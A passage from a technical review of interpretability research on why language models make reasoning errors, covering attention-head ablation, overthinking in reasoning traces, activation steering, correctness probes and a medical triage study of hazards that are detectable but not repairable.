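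The paper found four groups of heads that contribute to this token. The first locates the relevant rule, the second moves information about it, the third processes the facts and the fourth selects the answer. When Gemma-2-9B was correct, one head in the fourth group put more than 80% of the attention it gave to the problem on the right letter. A next step would be to test where this head attends when the first token is wrong, and whether redirecting its attention corrects the proof.

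### Losing track over many steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, began by studying the errors models make on familiar kinds of problem with more steps than usual, including long multiplications, sums of up to 50 numbers and simulations of short programs. In one task, a coin starts heads up, 50 people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say which side is up at the end. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, but the model works through the list, writing each person's name, what they did and the coin's new position.

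Qwen2.5-7B answered 46% of the 50-step problems correctly. In 78.6% of its errors, the model recalled the wrong name, such as "Alexander" when the next person on the list was Matthew, rather than making a mistake about the coin. A wrong name needn't change the final answer if the action is still right, but it probably means the model has lost track of its position in the list. On the other six tasks, one or two types of error likewise accounted for 52–100% of the model's mistakes.

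A model that gets each step right 98.5% of the time completes 50 steps without an error only 47% of the time. An increase in wrong answers on longer problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence that individual steps become harder. However, in the tasks that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the main types of error increased with length, while the combined total of other errors stayed roughly constant. They hypothesize that longer problems intensify competition between right and wrong signals inside the model.

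### Right and wrong signals in the same heads

To study this competition, Li and colleagues examined the token where an error occurred. They first looked for "answer-writing heads", which add information about the chosen token directly to the last position. For each head they computed

score = (lens probability with the head − lens probability without it) / lens probability with the head

where the lens probability is the logit lens's estimate for the chosen token at that layer. Dividing by the original probability matters because this probability rises sharply near the end of the network. Without the division, almost all the top heads were in the last two or three layers.

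In the coin task, six of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to two of these heads in runs where the model had made an error. On average, the wrong name ranked between second and third, and the right name between fourth and fifth. The same heads therefore supported both names, but the wrong one slightly more.

Li and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the answer indirectly, by changing the input to the answer-writing heads. They zeroed each head in turn at every token position and measured how the model's probabilities changed. Removing certain heads in the first and fourth layers destroyed both right and wrong predictions, so the researchers call these "basic" heads. Among the rest, almost entirely different heads supported right and wrong answers. The researchers call the ones that supported wrong answers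 "erroneous processing heads".

Removing a single head from this group could reverse an error. Zeroing any one of four such heads raised the right name's average probability by about 0.6. This result came from only ten errors, but in a later test on 100 new errors and 300 correct predictions from the coin and multiplication tasks, removing a single head corrected many of the errors and left most of the correct predictions intact. After removal, 14 of the 15 most important heads for the corrected answers were also among the top 15 for answers that had been right from the start.

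This is stronger evidence than the lens readings, but the name "erroneous processing head" is harder to justify. Three of the four most effective heads in the coin task were in the first layer. Heads there read only the original token vectors, before any reasoning has happened, so they can't carry out a faulty reasoning step. The error must arise when later layers use their output.

Whether a head counts as an erroneous processing head also depends on the task, as it did for false induction heads. The researchers identified eight such heads in Qwen2.5-7B by combining results from five tasks. Two of the eight are among the "basic" heads that the model needed for any valid prediction in the coin task.

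### Correcting errors while the model writes

Li and colleagues turned these findings into a method for correcting errors as a model generates its answer. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's uncertainty about each token, and intervene only when this exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. Use a small trained language model to choose three heads from the list of erroneous processing heads.
3. Remove each of the three separately and take a majority vote on the next token.

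They also tested a version in which an oracle with access to the right answers showed exactly where each error occurred. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks, in percent, and includes DoLa, which subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final one.

| Model | No intervention | DoLa | Correction method | Correction with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
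| Phi-3 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |

The correction method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 6.8 points. The model that chooses the heads was trained on data from five of the seven tasks, but the other two also improved, by 4 to 5 points. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B directly on the correct tokens from the same data raised its average by only 2.2 points.

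The comparison with DoLa may be less fair because the DoLa runs used a stronger penalty on repeated tokens than Qwen2.5-7B's usual settings, and these tasks require repeating names and numbers from the prompt.

Two other comparisons suggest that the choice of head matters. Deleting the model's preferred token and sampling another barely helped on the coin task and made multiplication worse, so forcing a different answer isn't enough. Choosing randomly from the list of heads worked less well than using the trained model to choose.

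The oracle result shows that much of the remaining difficulty is in finding the errors. Even with the oracle, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 61.3% of the problems, and the method couldn't reach that accuracy in practice, because the oracle identifies the wrong tokens in advance and so removes the risk of changing a correct one. Llama 3 8B got none of the multiplication problems right with or without the oracle, so removing one head evidently doesn't help when the model lacks an ability or can't use it.

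The gains were smaller on ordinary text. On a set of school mathematics problems with many steps, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 52.7% to 54.4% and Phi-3 from 52.5% to 53.9%. A simplified version also helped a model trained for long written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its average accuracy on three tasks rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, while its answers became about 14% shorter. (The next section covers models that continue reasoning for too long.)

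### Unreliable components and missing brackets

Competing signals can also cause errors in a much simpler task, closing brackets in computer code. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models short lines of Python such as "print(str(str(str(813", which needs four closing brackets. The models have a separate token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so each problem has one correct next token. All seven models made no errors when the line needed one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and all four GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

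The researchers applied the output step to each attention head and MLP neuron separately and checked which of the four bracket tokens it favoured most. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for one number of brackets, and only seven reached that level for more than one. We would partly expect this from components that don't count, because a head that always favours three brackets is 100% accurate when three are needed and 0% accurate otherwise.

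One CodeLlama head, L30H0, was almost 100% accurate for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open. The model adds this head's output to those of many others, so the final answer can be worse than the one this head's output alone would give.

Many of the other components raise right and wrong answers together. One CodeLlama neuron, for instance, raises the score for a single bracket when its activation is negative and for both three and four brackets when it is positive, so it can't promote four brackets without also promoting three. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion". They measured how often a token was correct when a component promoted it, and found no component with high precision.

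Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy with three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads had the same effect in every other model, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets. They couldn't explain this exception, since GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium had similar numbers of reliable heads.

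Suppose, for illustration, that three reliable heads each add 1 to the lead of the right answer, four brackets, over the wrong answer, three, and that 30 unreliable components each subtract 0.15. The wrong answer wins by 4.5 to 3. Doubling the reliable heads' outputs makes the right answer win by 6 to 4.5. This result is consistent with either too much noise or too weak a correct signal as the cause of the original error. The researchers only strengthened the reliable heads. Reducing the unreliable components' outputs would test their explanation more directly.

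More than one set of heads can work. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. However, a head can be important for the task without being safe to strengthen. Strengthening ten reliable heads in GPT-2 Medium gave nearly perfect accuracy, but accuracy fell to 4% when Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads that activation patching had identified as important at earlier positions. Later components use the information these five heads supply, so amplifying their outputs may disrupt later steps.

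Strengthening the top 20 heads did not seem to harm coding in general. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia-6.9B one more and Llama 2 7B nine more. The method also improved accuracy on some arithmetic tasks. Pythia-6.9B's score on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, though GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit. The training and test problems follow the same templates and differ only in the number to print, so the near-perfect scores don't show how well the method would work on varied code. Li and colleagues tested more varied problems and improved accuracy by removing heads that supported errors, but their gains were much smaller.

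## Reasoning models that continue after reaching the right answer

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, and ends this reasoning trace by generating a special token. It may not generate the token as soon as the trace contains the right answer. In an example from *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model counts how often "r" occurs in "strawberry". It spells out the word, checks each letter and correctly counts three, but then writes "Wait, but I think I might be making a mistake here".

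### Wasted steps and abandoned answers

If a model keeps the right answer, extra checking just wastes time, but sometimes the model abandons it. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a competition problem for which a model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had changed the answer to 198 on the grounds that it might have overcounted.

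Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call these two outcomes verbose and harmful overthinking. To measure them, they cut each trace at every line break, added a sentence claiming that the model had suddenly found the answer, and made it answer immediately. They counted a trace as harmful if any early answer was right but the final answer was wrong. The table shows their results for two models on GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition with whole-number answers). A step is one line of the trace.

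| Model and test | Final accuracy | Harmful overthinking | Accuracy if stopped at first right answer | Average steps, normal | Average steps, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

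The accuracy in the fourth column is unattainable in practice, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the right answer. The figures may also include lucky guesses. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used a similar method and found about three short-lived changes of answer per trace. With four options per question, a model that keeps changing its answer will often choose the right one at some point without having solved the problem.

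Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation using results from models that answer questions about images. Among the questions these models solved at some point, harmful overthinking was more common when they wrote their own answer (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%). Lucky guesses should produce the opposite pattern. The high rates on AIME also support their argument, since a model is unlikely to guess the right whole number, although the competition has only 30 problems.

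Stopping early reduces waste but doesn't reliably prevent harm. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models once their answer had stayed the same for two steps, which cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A model may move from a right answer to a wrong one and back again, so stopping early can leave it with a wrong answer it would have corrected. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined cases in which a stopping rule would have accepted a wrong answer. The model would have corrected itself in 42.4% of these cases when the rule relied on confidence, and in 54.8% when it relied on a repeated answer.

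Zhou and colleagues controlled trace length directly, adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish too soon. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The size of this decline is unreliable because it equals about half a problem, which is impossible if the model gives one answer to each problem, as the paper describes.

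The researchers also read 80 cases in which the model had abandoned a right answer. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 the text had degraded.

A similar pattern appears when models answer questions that require facts from several documents. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,080 responses from six models. The most persistent fault was using more documents than the question required, sometimes after the model had completed every necessary step.

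### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Dang and colleagues suggest that a model forms a quick guess from the question alone, which they call an internal bias. If its reasoning then leads to a different answer, the conflict triggers the extra checking. In the "strawberry" example, the model guesses two but counts three.

To estimate the guess, they made the model skip its reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. They then measured how far these direct answers were from the model's answer after reasoning. They tested three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, and split each set of questions in half by this distance. Reasoning traces were 21–43% longer in the half with the larger distances.

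Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues reply that the model first reached an answer after about the same number of tokens whatever the distance, so the extra length came afterwards. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an answer can be quick to reach and still hard to verify.

They therefore ran two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the trace contained an answer, and let the model continue. They measured the effect as

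reduction = (normal length − length after deletion) / (normal length − position of first answer)

On AIME 2024, the normal trace had 10,796 tokens, and the first answer came at token 5,023. Deletion shortened the trace to 7,706 tokens, a reduction of 3,090 tokens, equal to 53.5% of the 5,773 tokens after the first answer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after deletion | Reduction in later reasoning |
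|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Logic puzzles | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

Much of the removed reasoning was evidently unnecessary. Dang and colleagues attribute the gains on harder tasks largely to traces that would otherwise have repeated the same text without giving a final answer. But deleting the question removes both the source of the guess and the text the model would need to check its work, so we would expect less checking even if the model had never formed a guess.

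The other intervention changed the model's guess but not the question. The researchers took 500 letter-counting questions for which the direct answers had been close to the reasoned one. For each question, they fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a false answer and then asked it that question. They did the same with true answers for 500 questions whose direct answers had been far from the reasoned one. As controls, they fine-tuned the model on statements about other questions.

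False statements increased the average length from 355.5 tokens in the control to 454.9, while true statements reduced it from 600.8 to 412.1. This is better evidence for the proposed cause, because the control accounts for the general effects of fine-tuning. However, false statements also lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%, and true statements raised it from 67.0% to 76.6%. The training may therefore have affected the counting itself as well as the decision to check. The experiment covers only one model and one simple task, in Chinese.

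Dang and colleagues suggest that attention brings the guess back during reasoning. When the model wrote words that signal checking, its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. This fits their account, but attention would also rise if the model were only rereading the question to verify its answer.

Their account applies only where researchers can measure the distance between a guess and an answer, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. They acknowledge that they have no clear definition of internal bias for open-ended tasks.

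### Steering the model towards shorter reasoning

Other researchers have looked for overthinking in the model's activation space, the space of possible values of its internal vectors. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of mathematics questions. For one group, all five of the model's responses exceeded 16,000 tokens and contained many words such as "wait". For the other, all five stayed below 1,000 tokens and contained none. The difference between the average residual-stream vectors of the two groups gave a direction r, scaled to length 1. They then changed every residual-stream vector h by

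h′ = h − α · (r · h) r

where r · h measures how strongly h points along r. An α of 1 removes that component completely. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, traces at first became shorter as α increased. The effect then levelled off, and above 1.5 the length rebounded almost to normal. The intervention could also make the model's output collapse. Asked which power of 4 equals 8, it wrote a 1 followed by a long string of zeros.

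Huang and colleagues attribute the rebound to noise in the direction. They found that about ten dimensions captured over 70% of the variation in the vectors, and restricted r to a similarly low-dimensional space. Using the corrected direction shortened output by up to 71% while maintaining or improving accuracy on several mathematics tests. The rebound may also occur because an α above 1 reverses the component instead of removing it.

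It is less clear what the direction represents. Huang and colleagues took the vector at the end of the response for long responses, but at the end of the question for short ones. The direction may therefore partly distinguish the end of a long text from the end of a prompt. The questions also differed, and the ones with long responses were probably harder. The steering results show that the direction affects length, but they don't establish that it encodes a tendency to overthink.

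Hou, Li and You used a region instead of a direction in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026). They gave a model the right answers to 300 questions and asked for concise solutions. The vectors at paragraph breaks in these solutions formed a compact cluster, while those from ordinary traces were more spread out around it. They drew a boundary around the cluster using eight flat surfaces in a space of 10 to 16 dimensions. When a vector at a paragraph break falls outside the boundary, their method moves it to the nearest point inside.

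The table compares this method with three others. DEER stops the reasoning early, while SEAL and ReBalance steer it along a direction. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of tokens.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GPQA | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 82.1 / 4,476 | 33.3 / 8,241 | 87.7 / 7,818 |
| DEER | 72.2 / 2,578 | 29.7 / 7,655 | 76.2 / 6,993 |
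| SEAL | 82.4 / 3,460 | 33.8 / 6,620 | 87.0 / 6,559 |
| ReBalance | 83.0 / 3,697 | 22.7 / 9,071 | 85.5 / 7,475 |
| Region method | 83.2 / 2,949 | 36.4 / 5,651 | 88.5 / 6,898 |

Shortening reasoning can reduce accuracy. DEER lowered accuracy by about 10 points in mathematics and 11.5 in coding. On GPQA, ReBalance lowered the small model's accuracy and lengthened its output. The region method, however, used 12–53% fewer tokens across four models and six tests, and raised accuracy every time, by 0.4 to 12.1 points.

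Dang and colleagues tested whether several methods removed the influence of the first guess. In letter counting, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces were 31.5% longer for questions with distant guesses. Deleting the question reduced this gap to 15.2%. Four existing methods, including SEAL, shortened the traces, but the gap was still between 26.7% and 46.3%. One of the four, fine-tuning on short solutions, gave the highest accuracy in letter counting but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 50.0%.

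### A signal of correctness that the model does not fully use

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to predict whether an answer in the middle of a trace was right. The probe was highly accurate, and could make some of these predictions before the model had finished writing the answer. Using it to decide when to stop reduced the number of tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy. When Dang and colleagues applied the method to letter counting, traces became about 25% shorter and accuracy fell from 73.4% to 73.1%.

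*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can predict eventual success from the first few tokens of a trace, even after the researchers balanced the questions by difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but "fail to exploit it". The token savings show that an outside observer can use this information, but not that the model could use it in the same way, because the probe learned from answers that researchers had already marked right or wrong. Like the error detectors for factual questions, the probe may also respond to something that usually accompanies a right answer, such as a familiar type of problem.

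The model may already use some of this information. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, review research that links correctness signals in particular layers to a model's tendency to recheck its work. They also cite evidence that rechecking rarely changes the answer.

### A gate that ends the reasoning

A 2026 forum post examined what makes a model stop reasoning, mainly using Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. The post split the logit of the token that ends the reasoning into contributions from individual components. The MLP in layer 27 of 28 contributed about 40% of the logit, and the top eight components, most of them MLPs, contributed 71%. Attention heads contributed very little directly. The logit jumped when the model wrote a sentence stating its final answer, rather than building up gradually during the trace.

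The author then copied that sentence into the middle of the trace, after the point where the model could already give the right answer if forced to. The end token became the most likely next token in 94% of traces. The control tests gave much lower figures:

- With a different number in the same sentence, it was 8%.
- With the answer to another problem, it was 19%.
- With the right answer inserted before the model could give it reliably, it was 16%.
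- With a random sentence that stated no answer, it was 0%.

According to the post, the late MLPs act as a gate that opens when the model states an answer matching the one it has already computed. A model can therefore continue long after computing the right answer, because it has not yet stated it in a form that opens the gate. The post's estimates of when the answer is settled range from about 30% to about 50% of the way through the trace.

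Ablating the top four MLPs at sentence boundaries left the model unable to stop, although its text remained coherent. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier boundary made it stop about 99% of the time. The best single direction recovered only about 20% of the effect of copying the full state, which may help explain why steering along one direction often has limited success. The author found a similar gate in two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B.

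These interventions are good evidence that the late MLPs are needed to produce the end token, but weaker evidence that they compare two answers. The MLPs might only turn the result of an earlier comparison into a logit. The matching answer could also come from the text, because a trace often mentions a number several times before presenting it as the final answer. Repeating the test on traces where the number had not yet appeared would show whether the gate depends on an answer held only in the internal vectors.

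The gate and first-guess explanations may be compatible. If the model's internal answer to the "strawberry" question were still two when it wrote "three", the mismatch could keep the gate closed. Nobody has tested this connection.

### Errors that accumulate or grow

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, give a theoretical account of another way in which continuing can cause harm. They analysed a small attention model that learns to fit a line or plane to data. The model starts with an estimate of zero and improves it in steps. During training it sees short sequences of correct steps, and it must then repeat the learned step more times than it ever saw. Each step has the form

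next estimate = J · (current estimate) + input from the data

where J is a matrix that depends on what the model has learned. Along certain directions, J simply multiplies the estimate by a number, called an eigenvalue. If r is the eigenvalue for one such direction and c is the input along it, then

z(t+1) = r · z(t) + c

Suppose that c is 1, the right value is 2, and the correct step has r = 0.5. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if the model learns the correct step and two incorrect ones.

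| Step | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4 | 8.13 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 113.33 |

With r = 0.5, the estimate settles at the right value, and further steps do no harm. With r = 1, it reaches the right value at step 2 and then passes it, because every step adds 1. The squared error eventually grows in proportion to t², and Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation. With r = 1.5, each step also enlarges the existing estimate, so the error grows exponentially. They call this error amplification. If c were 0, the estimate would stay at zero and the error would not grow, whatever the value of r.

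More training steps don't always help. When each problem contains few data points, several rules can fit the training examples, and more training steps can first move the model from accumulation to amplification and only later lead it to the correct rule. A more realistic attention model, in which the multiplier can change from one step to the next, also got worse before it got better, although the two kinds of failure were harder to tell apart.

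The theory shows how a procedure that looks reasonable for a few steps can continue past the right answer. But a language model reasons in words and, unlike the theoretical model, can detect a mistake and change its method. The study did not measure eigenvalues in a language model, so it doesn't establish that either process made a model change 220 to 198.

### Similarities to layerwise overthinking

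In both layerwise overthinking and overthinking in a written trace, a right answer appears at an intermediate stage and then disappears. But the number of layers is fixed, while the length of a trace depends on when the model generates the end token. Everything the model writes also becomes input for later steps, so a single "Wait" can redirect the rest of the trace. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models use about as many layers per token as the models they were built from, so their gains come from longer text rather than deeper processing of each token.

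Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, come closest to connecting the two. They used the logit lens to compare the predictions of several late layers with the final prediction, then averaged the differences over the tokens in each written step to give the step a score. In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, steps with extremely high scores often introduced an error just after a correct step. Predictions may therefore change sharply across the late layers when a model abandons a right answer.

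However, Sun and colleagues took these high-scoring steps only from traces that contained faulty reasoning, so they were likely to find errors in them. Steps with equally high scores in sound traces might be harmless. The score also measures how much a prediction changes, not whether it moves away from the right token. To connect the two kinds of overthinking, researchers could check whether a middle layer still favours the right answer at the token where the model first writes the wrong one.

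## Medical triage: errors that could be detected inside a model but not repaired

A signal that accompanies an error can help repair it only if changing the signal changes the answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* on medical triage, the task of recognising which patients need urgent care. A physician wrote 200 of their 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged 144 cases hazardous and 256 benign.

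Two models read each case and wrote a recommendation. A hazard counted as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911", "same day" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and cleared 84% of the benign cases. Steerling-8B, whose internal concepts people can inspect and edit, detected 51 hazards (35%) and cleared 70% of the benign cases.

### What a probe could read

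Basu and colleagues trained a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, at each of Qwen's 28 layers to predict the physicians' labels:

P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the layer's residual-stream vector averaged over the input tokens, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time.

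The researchers subtract Qwen's 45.1% detection rate from this figure and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. But the first number measures how well the probe ranks pairs of cases, while the second is the share of hazards that Qwen flagged. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and Qwen 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring. The list of phrases included "call your doctor" but missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to those might contain none of the listed phrases.

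The probe may also have had an easier task than Qwen. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so vocabulary or writing style may explain much of its success. Testing it separately on the written cases and the real messages would help show how much.

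### Why readable information may go unused

A probe shows that a vector contains information about a property, but not that later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing and have no later use. For example, if a message mentions chest pain, the average of its token vectors will probably reflect those words whether or not the model has judged the patient to be in danger.

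*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property, such as verb tense, from models trained on data in which that property could not help with the task.

It is more suggestive when a probe can read the right answer from a model that is answering wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 74% of trials that a model had answered wrongly, and interprets this as information that was present but not used. However, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show with a mathematical counterexample that a probe's success on errors alone can't establish that the model discarded information it could have used. Researchers need to intervene on the model to test that.

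### The four repair methods

The table gives the main result for each method. "Broken" means that Qwen or Steerling detected a hazard before the intervention but missed it afterward.

| Method | Model | Misses corrected | Detections broken | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | Random concepts: 26 corrected, 29 broken |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | Random features: 0 corrected, 0 broken |
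| Logit lens and patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | None reported |
| Truthfulness direction, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | None at this strength |

These figures cover only hazardous cases. A method that made the model send every patient to hospital would correct all the misses and cause no new ones, so we would also need to know how many benign cases the steered models flagged as hazardous.

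### Concept steering

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, designed to make predictions through concepts with human-readable names. Each of its 33,732 named concepts has an activation between 0 and 1, and the model sums the concepts' vectors, weighted by these activations. For each physician-written case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards and replaced those activations with fixed values.

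Surprisingly, the best of the five settings switched the hazard concepts off. It introduced more misses than it corrected, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of switching off random concepts. The chosen concepts were almost equally active in detected hazards (0.053 on average) and missed ones (0.051), which left little difference for the intervention to exploit.

Chance may explain most of the changes. Steerling's original answers were randomly sampled and detected 36% of these hazards. If a second answer were independent of the first, rerunning the model would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the detections.

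Steerling was also a poor choice for testing whether a model fails to use information it has internally. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the benign cases, so it could barely tell them apart. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a post from Steerling's developer, describes it as a base model that has not been tuned to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues did not report a probe for Steerling, so they have no evidence that its internal representations distinguished the cases better than its answers did.

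The intervention did not reach everything inside the model, either. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), predictions also draw on about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and on a separate path for whatever the concepts leave out. In Nguyen's own tests, which added concepts in a different way, the average score for how well the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783. Concept steering can therefore change what Steerling writes about, which is easier than making it assess a patient's condition correctly.

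### Sparse autoencoder features

Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen, using 62,662 token vectors from the 400 cases. Of its 16,384 features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. They set the 20 most strongly associated features to their average level in detected hazards, and then to twice that level. Neither change altered any of Qwen's answers.

They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they had also rebuilt layer 14's vector from the autoencoder, which makes only an approximate copy. We would expect this alone to change a few replies, even in the control with random features. A complete absence of change could mean that a technical fault kept the intervention from affecting the computation. Comparing the next layer's values with and without the intervention would show whether it had any effect.

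The autoencoder was also weak. It was trained on fewer than four vectors per feature, and about 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse.

The researchers' method of choosing features may have been another problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that describe the input from features that affect the output, and finds that the first kind steer poorly even when they seem relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that choosing the features with the strongest statistical association is not the best way to steer. For example, a feature that responds to the words "severe bleeding" could reliably indicate a hazard without making the model more likely to recommend an ambulance.

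### Logit lens with activation patching

The researchers then used the logit lens to track words such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance" at the last input token. At the final layer, these words ranked about 13,000th on average for detected hazards and 16,000th for missed ones, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000. Low ranks are unsurprising because a free-text reply seldom begins with a word like "ambulance".

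The two groups differed most clearly at layer 22, so the researchers intervened there. They call this activation patching, but instead of copying a value from another run, they added a direction:

h′ = h + α · d

where d is the average vector for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, scaled to length 1. At a strength (α) of 1, this corrected six misses and broke six detections. At a strength of 5, it corrected 16 and broke five.

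### The truthfulness direction

The fourth method used what the researchers call a truthfulness separator vector. The name comes from *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* by Park, Du and colleagues (2025), who trained such a vector to make hallucinations easier to detect, not to correct them. In the triage study, the vector is the difference between the averages for detected and missed hazards at layer 23. The third method uses the same formula one layer away, so the two methods' similar results count as roughly one finding.

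This method also has the most informative control. The net gain is the number of misses corrected minus the number of detections broken.

| Strength | Truthfulness direction, net gain | Random direction, net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +10 | −6 |
| 10 | +15 | Not completed |

At a strength of 5, the chosen direction clearly did better than a random one, so the effect is unlikely to come just from disturbing the model. But the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may have inflated the gain. The direction may also reflect wording. If about half of the "missed" hazards received replies that recommended care in the third person, some of the 19 corrections could be replies that changed from "the patient's provider" to "your provider".

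### Does the signal drive the answer?

One explanation for the failures is that the probe found information that has little effect on Qwen's decision. The probe's high score at the earliest layer supports this, as does the fact that the probe read an average over the whole input while the two direction methods changed only the last token.

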